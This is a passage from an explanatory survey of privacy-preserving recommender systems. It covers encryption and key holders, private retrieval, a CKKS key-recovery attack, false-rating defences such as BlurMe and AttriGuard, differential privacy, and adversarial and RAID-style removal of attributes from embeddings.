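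*PADER* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recommender without a central platform, in which shops and customers train the model together on encrypted data. This keeps customers' ratings and friendships private, but each shop still knows what its customers buy from it, because it has to take payment and fulfil the order. Purchases reveal gender and smoking rather well, so a large shop could infer both without any ratings.

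If Ana submits her next rating in readable form, the host can start a new collection of her ratings. If she encrypts it, it helps other users only after the service trains a model on it, and someone usually has to decrypt that model before using it. The decrypted model is an output that reveals something about the people whose ratings it was trained on.

Some designs give the output directly to the recommender. *Privacy-Preserving Socialized Recommendation based on Multi-View Clustering in a Cloud Environment* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes one. A social network calculates how similar a new customer is to other people and sends the encrypted similarity scores to a recommendation service. The service combines them with its own unencrypted ratings without seeing the scores themselves. The network then decrypts the result and returns a ranked list of items to the service.

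Even if the scores are encrypted, a service that sees the ranked list can narrow them down. Suppose Ben gave film A 5 stars and film B 1 star, Chloe did the opposite, and there are no other users. If film A ranks first for a new customer, then 5b + c > b + 5c, where b and c are the customer's similarities to Ben and Chloe, so the customer is more like Ben. If Ben has told the service his politics, the service now has some evidence about the customer's politics.

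### Fetching an item without naming it

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an entry from a database without revealing which one. In one version, two servers hold identical copies of the database. Suppose it has four entries, 12, 7, 30 and 4, and Ana wants the third. Her device picks some entries at random, say the first and the fourth, and asks one server for their total, which is 16. It asks the other server for the total of the same entries plus the third, which is 46. The difference is 30, the entry she wanted. Each server receives only a random selection, which doesn't reveal that entry unless the two selections are compared. Versions with a single server rely on homomorphic encryption.

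*Multi-Selection for Recommendation Systems* (Sarmasarkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 search system that ranks documents privately. The device sends an encrypted query, the server returns encrypted scores for the documents on a topic, and the device picks the best match and fetches its web address by private retrieval.

Private retrieval closes the most obvious gap for small items, but it is only a partial answer. The servers must read much of the database for every request, because any parts they skipped would show what the user didn't want. This is practical for web addresses but not for a large film library. When the user opens a web address, the website still sees a visitor. Henzinger and colleagues mention anonymising services such as Tor as another way to fetch items, but these don't help someone who must log in to watch. Private retrieval works with a flat monthly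 fee, but not with a charge per film unless the payment is private too.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer resources but protects less. The device sends the server a deliberately inaccurate profile, the server returns several films, and the device privately picks the one that best suits the real profile. In a test on MovieLens, this achieved about 97% of the best possible score, compared with 91% when the server returned a single film. The server still learns the rough profile and the short list, and the final choice stays hidden only until the user plays the film.

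### Who holds the key

A privacy claim that mentions encryption should also explain who can decrypt. Nikolaenko, Ioannidis and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy-Preserving Matrix Factorization*, gave the key to a second company. Their system works as follows:

1. Users encrypt their ratings with the second company's public key and send them to the recommender, which can't decrypt them.
2. The recommender adds random masks to the encrypted ratings and passes them on.
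3. The second company decrypts them but sees only masked values.
4. It builds a garbled circuit, a scrambled program that someone can run once without being able to read its inputs or intermediate steps.
5. The recommender runs the program, which removes the masks, factorizes the ratings and outputs the films' lists of numbers.

The recommender learns each film's list and how many films each user has rated. It can send the films' lists to Ana, whose device works out her own list and her recommendations. If the two companies cooperated, they could decrypt every rating, since one has the encrypted ratings and the other has the key.

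Nikolaenko and colleagues also describe how a malicious recommender could learn from the output which films Ana has rated. It feeds her real ratings into the program along with dummy ratings for everyone else. Every film's list starts with a length of exactly 1, and only the lists for films Ana has rated end up with a different length. To prevent this, users attach a code to each rating, and the program outputs nothing useful if any rating is missing, altered or invented.

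One pass of the computation over 14,683 ratings of 40 films took 2.9 hours on two 16-core servers. The method in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Matrix Factorization via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2016) reduced this to 1.5 minutes on a personal computer, but according to Henzinger and colleagues, it reveals which films each user has rated.

Chai and colleagues considered a second company hard to find in practice, so they had one user's device generate a secret key and share it with all the others. Training then works as in their unencrypted design, except that the server stores the films' lists and receives the corrections only in encrypted form. It can add the corrections to the lists without being able to read either.

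Every user has the key, which the server lacks, and can therefore decrypt every other user's corrections. If one user gives the server the key, the server can read all the corrections and recover everyone's ratings with the method that Chai and colleagues discovered. Their experiment had 610 users. If each of them had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on the key, the chance that at least one did would be 46%. The server could also get the key by opening its own user account. Chai and colleagues assume that all users are honest and leave collusion for future work.

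Their system also has a fast version, in which devices upload corrections only for films the user has rated. With 2,560 films, one pass took about 5.6 minutes, compared with 96 minutes when every device uploaded something for every film. But this version reveals which films each person has rated, which is already evidence about gender.

Nudge divides trust among three servers run by independent organisations. Each server holds pieces of the ratings that look random. The servers train a model on these pieces, then send each user pieces of her recommendations, which only her device puts together. On the Netflix data, with about 463,000 users, training took 50 minutes and cost $37, whereas ordinary training takes under a minute and costs about five cents.

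| Design | Who can decrypt users' data | What the host learns | What undoes the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaenko and colleagues | The second company | The films' lists, and how many films each user rated | The two companies colluding |
| Chai and colleagues | Every user | In the fast version, which films each user rated | One user colluding with the server |
| Nudge | Any two of the three servers together | The films' lists, how many films each user rated, and when | Two servers colluding |
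| HE-LRM | The user | Nothing from the prediction itself | A host that departs from the procedure and watches what the user does next |

Henzinger and colleagues state that the trained model reveals something about users' behaviour. They suggest adding noise, which lowered the quality score from 0.29 to 0.24.

Confidential hardware can also hold the key. It is a processor with a sealed area that decrypts data, computes on it and encrypts the result, while the owner of the machine cannot read what is inside. This is much faster than computing on encrypted data, and Nikolaenko and colleagues suggest running their second party on it. But users have to trust the manufacturer, and Henzinger and colleagues warn of side-channel attacks, which infer what happens inside the sealed area from traces such as timing. Even a chip without these weaknesses does not protect output that the host can read.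 If the sealed program picks films for Ana and sends the list to the host in readable form, the host can infer as much from that list as if it had picked the films itself.

### When a published result reveals the key

HE-LRM and many other systems use CKKS, an encryption scheme that tolerates small errors in exchange for speed. Li and Micciancio (2021) showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that publishing decrypted CKKS results can reveal the secret key, not just the facts that can be inferred from those results.

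In a toy version, the secret key is 7, and adding or subtracting multiples of 101 keeps every result between 0 and 100. To encrypt 40, a device picks a random number, 12, and a small secret error, 2. It sends 12 together with 40 + 2 − 12 × 7 = −42, which becomes 59 after adding 101. Decrypting gives 59 + 12 × 7 = 143, which becomes 42 after subtracting 101, close enough to 40 for most purposes.

An eavesdropper who saw the 12 and the 59 can't work out the key, even knowing that the hidden number was 40, because the error is unknown. But if the service publishes the result as 42, the eavesdropper knows that 12 times the key must equal 42 − 59 = −17, which becomes 84, so the key is 7. If the service had rounded the result to 40, the same calculation would have given the wrong key, 91. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could try every possible error, but a real key consists of thousands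 of numbers, and every equation has its own error.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on the main open-source libraries that offered CKKS, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib. All of them were vulnerable, and an attacker who only watched could typically recover the key within seconds. In one of their examples, hospitals encrypt patients' records and upload them to a cloud service, which calculates statistics for an investigator. Even a single average that is harmless in itself could allow the investigator to decrypt every record.

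The attack doesn't work on Ana as long as her device doesn't share her decrypted scores. It could work if her app reported the exact scores to the host, for example to help engineers check the predictions. The host has the encrypted versions of those scores, so it could calculate her key and read everything she had encrypted with it.

Cheon, one of the inventors of CKKS, replied to an early version of the paper with Hong and Kim in *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (2020), which discusses the applications at risk and how the libraries responded. *Making CKKS More Secure*, by the developers of another library, OpenFHE, likewise describes the problem as affecting certain special applications. Li, Micciancio and colleagues repaired the scheme in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* by adding random noise to each result before anyone sees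 it.

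## How noise, false ratings and attribute removal limit inference

Encryption doesn't reduce what a recommendation reveals about a user, so a protection against inference has to change the ratings, the trained model or the recommendation itself. Users can falsify their own ratings without the host's cooperation, but they have to trust a host that promises to add noise to their data, because it can stop doing so or keep the original data without their noticing.

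### False ratings

BlurMe, developed by Weinsberg and colleagues, is a method of hiding a user's gender by adding false ratings, chosen using the kind of classifier an attacker would use. *AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) describes how it chooses the films. Logistic regression gives every film a weight, for example positive if a high rating points to a man and negative if it points to a woman. For a woman, BlurMe adds ratings for films she hasn't rated, starting with the film that points most strongly to a man and working down the list. It gives each film its average rating.

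Suppose Ana has given 4 stars to a romance with a weight of −0.5 and 2 stars to a war film with a weight of 0.2. Her score is −0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = −1.6. The classifier's probability that she is a woman is 1 / (1 + e^score), or 83%. False ratings raise the score:

| Ana's profile | Score | Probability of "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Her own two ratings | −1.6 | 83% |
| Plus a western, weight 0.3, 3 stars | −0.7 | 67% |
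| Plus a boxing film, weight 0.25, 3 stars | 0.05 | 49% |
| Plus a submarine film, weight 0.2, 4 stars | 0.85 | 30% |

Two false ratings turn the guess into a coin toss, and the third pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer.

Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson (2021), in *Towards user-oriented privacy for recommender system data*, reran BlurMe on MovieLens. They altered every profile, whereas the original tests altered a tenth of the data at a time. They also tried a variant that removes ratings typical of the user's own gender. The second column of the table is based on the average MovieLens user, who has about 166 ratings.

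| False ratings added | For an average user | AUC, adding only | AUC, adding and removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 3 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 8 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

An AUC of 0.05 leaves users exposed, because an attacker who reverses the classifier's predictions gets an AUC of 0.95, higher than the 0.87 against people who hid nothing. Knowing the gender of a few users would be enough to show the attacker that the predictions need reversing. Slokom and colleagues therefore aim for 0.50, where reversing gains nothing. The right amount to add varies between services, since adding 5% brought the AUC to 0.48 on MovieLens but to 0.41 on Flixster.

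BlurMe's added ratings can also be detected. If the software gave *Gone with the Wind* to every man in MovieLens who hadn't rated it, the film's popularity would jump, and a chart of ratings per film would show which films the software uses. Some men would also object to having that film in their profile because it romanticizes the slave-owning South. Slokom and colleagues' version, PerBlur, stops adding a film once its number of ratings has doubled. To suit each user's taste, it takes the 50 films most typical of the other gender and picks the ones rated by the most people with similar taste. A man who likes family dramas might get a family drama popular with women, where BlurMe would have given him the same romance as everyone else.

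Recommenders trained on the altered ratings performed about as well as those trained on the originals. But PerBlur needs other people's ratings to find users with similar taste, so the host is in the best position to run it. Slokom and colleagues designed it for data that is stolen or that a later owner repurposes. It works in those cases only if the host has deleted the original ratings.

### An attacker who knows the method

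The attacker in these tests had trained a classifier on unaltered ratings and knew nothing about the false ones. A host can do better by training a new classifier on altered profiles. Some of the people who disclose their gender will also use the software, which gives the host labeled examples, or it can run the published method on its own data. If the software adds the same western and the same boxing film to most women's profiles, the new classifier will learn that a romance together with those two films points to a woman. The AUC of 0.48 therefore measures protection only against an attacker who doesn't know that ratings have been altered.

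A streaming service can also check ratings against the films Ana has played, so it can easily discount a rating for a western she never started. False ratings are more plausible on a site where people review things they bought or watched elsewhere.

AttriGuard tries to hide an attribute even from an attacker who knows its method. It runs on the user's device, for example as a browser extension, and does not ask for the attribute it is hiding. Jia and Gong point out that software that holds everyone's true attributes, as BlurMe must, would expose all of them if someone broke into it. AttriGuard works in two phases. Suppose it is hiding which of three cities Ana lives in.

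In the first phase, the software finds, for each city, the smallest change to Ana's ratings that would make a classifier predict that city. It trains its own classifier because it has no access to the attacker's. Changes that fool one classifier usually fool others trained for the same task, since they learn similar patterns. Ana lives in Leeds and the classifier already predicts Leeds from her ratings, so that city needs no changes. York might need 3 changed ratings and Hull 6.

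In the second phase, the software picks a city at random and makes the changes for that city. If it picks each city a third of the time, it changes 3 ratings on average, and an attacker learns nothing from the classifier's answer about where Ana lives. If she allows only 2 changes on average, the software has to pick the cities that need fewer changes more often, for example with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. The classifier then outputs Leeds half the time, so an attacker who knows the whole method still does better than a one-in-three guess. Ana can also choose whether to allow edits to existing ratings, new ratings, or both.

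Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on people's ratings of apps in Google's app store, with the user's city as the attribute. Changing an average of at most 4 ratings per person cut the attacker's accuracy by 75% for several attacks, including some that adapted to the defence. A cut that large was possible partly because there are many cities to choose from. With only two options for gender, an attacker who was usually wrong could reverse the guesses, so no defence could usefully cut accuracy on gender by 75%.

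AttriGuard gives no mathematical guarantee against the best possible attack. Other researchers had worked out how to calculate the best defence against an attacker who knows which defence is used, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of items. Fifty television shows that a person either likes or doesn't allow 2⁵⁰ profiles, about a quadrillion. Salamatian and colleagues, who ran the television survey, made the calculation manageable by treating each group of similar users as one, but this loses the guarantee.

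### Learning one's own profile

When a user adds false ratings, the host still receives the true ones. The protocol in *How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems* gives the host no readable ratings. The host keeps the films' lists of numbers and Ana keeps her ratings. At the end, only Ana learns her own list, which lets her predict how she would rate any film. The host learns how many films she rated unless she adds dummy items to hide the number.

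If each film's list has a single entry v, and r is her rating, the best value for her own number is

u = (sum of r × v) / (sum of v × v)

Suppose she gave 4 stars to film A, whose number is 2, and 3 stars to film B, whose number is 1. Then u = (8 + 3) / (4 + 1) = 2.2. Neither side can do this sum alone, because the host has the v's and Ana has the r's. They do it together:

1. Ana's device encrypts her ratings with a key that only it holds.
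2. For every film in the catalogue, the host prepares disguised versions of both products. It multiplies them by a secret number, 7 here, and adds random numbers that cancel out in the final totals. Homomorphic encryption lets it do this without reading her ratings.
3. The device fetches the entries for films A and B by oblivious transfer, a form of private retrieval that also stops the user from reading any entry she didn't ask for.
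4. The device decrypts its entries and adds them up. For the top of the fraction it might receive 7 × 8 + 20 = 76 and 7 × 3 − 20 = 1, which makes 77. For the bottom it might receive 7 × 4 + 13 = 41 and 7 × 1 − 13 = −6, which makes 35. The answer is 77 / 35 = 2.2.

On a laptop, with 100 films, ten ratings and lists of eight numbers, the user's part of the calculation took less than 2 seconds and the host's part less than 1.5 seconds, and the messages totalled less than 2 MB. The total size of the messages grows with the square root of the number of films, but the host's work grows in proportion to that number. For a catalogue the size of MovieLens, with about 3,700 films, the host would need nearly a minute per user on one processor core, though it can split the work among many cores.

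The security proof covers a curious host that follows the protocol. The films' lists usually come from users who hand over their ratings, and Ana's ratings never improve them. The host still learns which films she plays, as it does under encryption.

The 2014 protocol by Ioannidis and colleagues gives the host more information but uses a simpler exchange. Alex, who gave the romance 4 stars and the war film 2, illustrates the principle. The host publishes each gender's typical ratings, and Alex subtracts those for Alex's own gender before sending anything. If Alex is a woman, the host receives 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 for the romance and 2 − 2.6 = −0.6 for the war film. These differences reflect taste and noise, neither of which depends on gender in Bhagat and colleagues' model.

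*How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems* lists several drawbacks of the protocol for hiding attributes. The host has to publish part of what it knows, its predictions become less accurate, and it can still infer every attribute the protocol was not set up to hide. Some users must also disclose the hidden attribute so that the host can learn the typical ratings, and few would do so for an attribute such as drug addiction.

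### Noise on the device

Differential privacy comes in a local version, in which each device adds noise to its user's data before sending it, and a central version, in which the host adds the noise. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, give both definitions. A method f satisfies the local version if, for any two users' records t and t′ and any output t*,

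Pr[f(t) = t*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(t′) = t*]

Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. For any output the host receives, no record can be more than e^ε times as likely as another to have produced it. A smaller ε requires more noise and gives more privacy.

The simplest such method is randomized response. When asked whether Ana liked a romance, her device sends the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, it sends the true answer 73% of the time.

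The definition limits attribute inference. Because the inequality holds for every pair of records, it also holds between women's records as a group and men's records as a group. After seeing the output, an attacker's odds that Ana is a woman can be at most e^ε times what they were before. If the attacker starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, then with ε = 1 the odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 1, or about 73%.

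The privacy budgets of separate answers add up. If Ana's device sends ten ratings with ε = 0.5 each, the total is 5 and the odds can reach 148 to 1, a probability of 99.3%. The table also shows the maximum probability for an attribute that 10% of people have.

| Total ε | Highest possible confidence, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 15% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |

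A service that advertises "ε = 0.5" may mean 0.5 per rating, which is the first row, while the last row applies to each user's ratings taken together. A user with 100 ratings at 0.5 each has a total ε of 50, at which the ceiling does not limit inference.

These are upper limits, and a real attacker will usually fall well short of them. Suppose again that 80% of women and 20% of men like the romance. Without noise, learning that Ana liked it raises the probability that she is a woman to 80%. With ε = 1, a report that she liked it raises the probability to only 64%. Now take ten such films with ε = 0.5 each. If all ten noisy answers indicated a woman, the attacker would be 95% sure. But on average, fewer than six of a woman's ten answers would indicate a woman, and even with six the attacker would be only 64% sure.

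Local differential privacy needs a lot of noise because it protects the whole record. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, describe a version for recommenders that keeps each film a person liked with the probability above and adds each other film with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε). In their MovieLens data, the average person has liked 138 of 3,258 films. If that person's device applied the rule to the whole catalogue with ε = 1, it would report about 101 of the real likes and 839 invented ones. Jia and Gong found that local differential privacy needed much more noise to reduce an attacker's accuracy to the same level as AttriGuard, which only has to hide one attribute from an attacker with a classifier.

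### Noise that the host adds

In the central version, the host collects the true data and adds noise to what it calculates. The definition compares two whole datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's data. For any set O of possible results,

Pr[f(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ O]

Here f is the whole analysis, such as training a recommender. The result must be almost as likely without Ana's data as with it. Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2020) note in *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* that some systems mask only a single rating and others a user's entire history. A guarantee that covers only single ratings is much weaker for someone who has rated hundreds of films.

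This kind of noise barely changes population patterns because one person hardly affects them. Suppose 800 of a service's 1,000 women like the romance, and 200 of its 1,000 men do. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the host can protect everyone by adding noise of about that size. It might publish 801 and 199.

Under the local version, each of the 2,000 devices gives the wrong answer 27% of the time. The host would then expect about 639 of the women and 361 of the men to report liking the film. It can correct for the known rate of wrong answers, but its estimate of the 800 women who like it will typically be off by about 30. With a million women, the central error would still be about 1, while the local error would be nearly 1,000, which is only a tenth of a percent of the women. Local noise therefore also preserves strong patterns when enough people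 take part, but patterns among the few fans of an obscure film disappear much sooner.

Anyone who knows the published figures and learns that Ana liked the romance can still conclude that she is probably a woman. Similarly, the attacks on Jayaraman and Evans's hospital model still worked after training with noise.

Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov brought the central version to recommenders in 2009 by building it into leading methods from the Netflix Prize. As Beigi and colleagues describe it, they added noise to a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly ratings of each pair of films rise and fall together, and the recommender then works from the noisy table. The table records patterns such as people who like one costume drama tending to like another, which no single subscriber influences much.

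A host that adds this noise has already seen every rating. Beigi and colleagues state that they protect users from outside attackers and treat the recommender as trusted, as do Zhang and colleagues in their paper on graph embedding.

### What the noise costs

The host can add noise to the ratings before training, to the gradients during training, or to the finished recommendations. The last option is the simplest, but each list of suggestions uses up more of the privacy budget. If each list uses ε = 0.1, opening the app 100 times uses a total of 10. Parsarad and Wagner note that the noise has to grow with the number of queries, which may make the suggestions useless.

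When a host adds noise during training, the privacy loss stays the same however many suggestions the model later makes. The usual method first limits how far any one example can move the model. If the limit is 1, the host shrinks a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). It then averages the gradients in the batch, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the model.

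Parsarad and Wagner measured the effect of training noise on four recommenders, using MovieLens and Yelp reviews of Arizona businesses. They scored each recommender's top ten suggestions for each user. At an ε of about 1, a neural network called NCF lost less than 10% of its score, and two methods based on matrix factorization lost more. The fourth recommender, which compresses each user's history and reconstructs it, did badly on Yelp even without noise. The average Yelp user in the data had 18 ratings, compared with 138 in MovieLens.

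Reducing the noise mainly improved suggestions of popular items, and users with niche tastes got the worst suggestions in nearly every setting. The noise also slowed training. One pass over the Yelp data took NCF 21 minutes instead of 28 seconds.

For a service that needs accuracy and has a moderate budget, Parsarad and Wagner recommend adding noise in training rather than on the device, because the host can then learn from everyone's true ratings together. Their results are less clear, since noise on the device gave better suggestions in four of the eight combinations of recommender and dataset. They also warn that the same ε may not mean the same level of privacy for both methods. In their tests, the local ε applies to each reported item, so comparing the two at ε = 1 can make the local version look better than it should.

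### Training against an attacker

A host can also try to remove one attribute from users' embeddings while preserving the rest. Beigi and colleagues' system, RAP, does this through adversarial training, in which a recommender and a simulated attacker train together. The attacker receives a user's embedding, the items she has rated and the recommender's current suggestions, and learns to predict her gender, age and occupation. The recommender learns to suggest items she will like while making the attacker fail. RAP gives the attacker the suggestions because a user whose ratings are perfectly disguised can still reveal these attributes by accepting new recommendations that fit her.

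Beigi and colleagues report better results than BlurMe's. Slokom and colleagues call the evidence weak because BlurMe performed far worse in that comparison than in its original tests or in their own rerun.

A more general problem is that the recommender learns to fool one particular attacker, but a real attacker can use a different classifier. In an extreme example from *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), on listening data from the music service Last.fm, an attacker could infer gender from NCF's embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 before adversarial training and 0.98 after it.

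This may be because the easiest way to make a classifier fail is to swap the positions of women's and men's embeddings. The imitation attacker then misclassifies everyone, but a new attacker trained on the altered embeddings can easily tell the two groups apart. Feng and colleagues attribute the general weakness of adversarial training to instability, but do not explain this result.

### Making the groups overlap

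RAID makes the embeddings of women and men overlap so completely that no classifier can separate them, and it does this without training against a simulated attacker. The recommender first trains normally for a few rounds. The host then calculates a shared target between the two groups and pulls both towards it as training continues.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, three women have 1, 2 and 3, and three men have 5, 6 and 7. RAID matches the groups in order, 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and 3 with 7, and moves each pair to its midpoint. Both groups end up at 3, 4 and 5. Someone with a 4 could be a man or a woman, but the woman who had the highest number among the women still does, so part of what distinguished her taste survives. Moving everybody to 4 would hide gender just as well but leave nothing for the recommender to use, so RAID penalizes targets that are too compact. RAID also moves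 the larger group less, which disturbs fewer people's recommendations. With 2.5 men to every woman, the first pair would meet at about 3.9 instead of 3.

Feng and colleagues compared RAID with three other defences on MovieLens. The attacker, a neural network, trained on 80% of the users' embeddings after the defence had altered them, then guessed the gender of the remaining users. This is a harder test than PerBlur's because the attacker trained on protected data. The table gives the attacker's balanced accuracy for three recommenders and, in brackets, the share of users whose held-out film appeared in the top ten recommendations.

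| Defence | DMF | NCF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 (10.4%) | 0.75 (10.6%) | 0.70 (10.0%) |
| Noise added to the embeddings | 0.44 (4.9%) | 0.73 (1.5%) | 0.43 (4.2%) |
| Correction after training | 0.49 (10.0%) | 0.50 (8.0%) | 0.50 (8.0%) |
| Adversarial training | 0.61 (9.7%) | 0.52 (9.8%) | 0.60 (8.3%) |
| RAID | 0.50 (8.9%) | 0.50 (9.8%) | 0.50 (8.5%) |

On NCF, noise ruined the recommendations and hid almost nothing. On MovieLens, RAID reduced the attacker to chance on all three recommenders. It lowered recommendation quality by about 6% on average over all the datasets. The correction after training, which adjusts a finished model without using the ratings, protected users as well as RAID on MovieLens and gave better recommendations than RAID on DMF. On Last.fm the correction barely helped, leaving the attacker's score at 0.70 or more. RAID was also weaker on Last.fm,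 where it reduced the attacker to chance on two recommenders but only lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.64 on LightGCN.

Protection is best at exactly 0.50, so the 0.43 and 0.44 after noise are no better than RAID's 0.50. As with the AUC in the BlurMe tests, an attacker who is wrong 57% of the time about a two-way choice can reverse every answer and be right 57% of the time. Scores this far below chance can also be an accident of the test, in which case reversing the answers would not help with new users.

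The same caution applies to RAID's other results. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, scored 0.41 against RAID, which Feng and colleagues count as an improvement on 0.50. If that result held for new users, the attacker could reverse its predictions and score 0.59. Several other attackers scored between 0.52 and 0.53. The neural network's score also rose from 0.50 to 0.53 as the share of users whose gender was known to the attacker increased from 20% to 80%. RAID seems to remove most of the signal on MovieLens, but perhaps not all of it.

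### The ratings behind the embeddings

RAID protects users if someone steals the embeddings, buys the model or receives the embeddings as a supplier. It can also make the suggestions less revealing. If a recommender calculates them from only the user's embedding and the films' lists, then by the bound from information theory, the suggestions can't carry more information about her gender than the embedding does. Part of the accuracy is probably lost because the recommender can no longer use the real differences between women's and men's tastes.

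Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the original training data, which they name as a limitation. The host has that data, so it can run RAID, release only protected embeddings, and still train a logistic regression on the ratings. Such a model reached an AUC of 0.87 for gender on MovieLens. Like FedAU2, RAID also needs users' values for the attribute it removes, so to protect Ana's medical condition, the host would first have to find out or guess who has it.

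The host could delete the ratings after training the model and keep only the protected embeddings. But a recommender needs new ratings to keep up with new films and changing tastes, and the host would want the old ones for the next round of training. Users would also be unable to check that the host had deleted their ratings.
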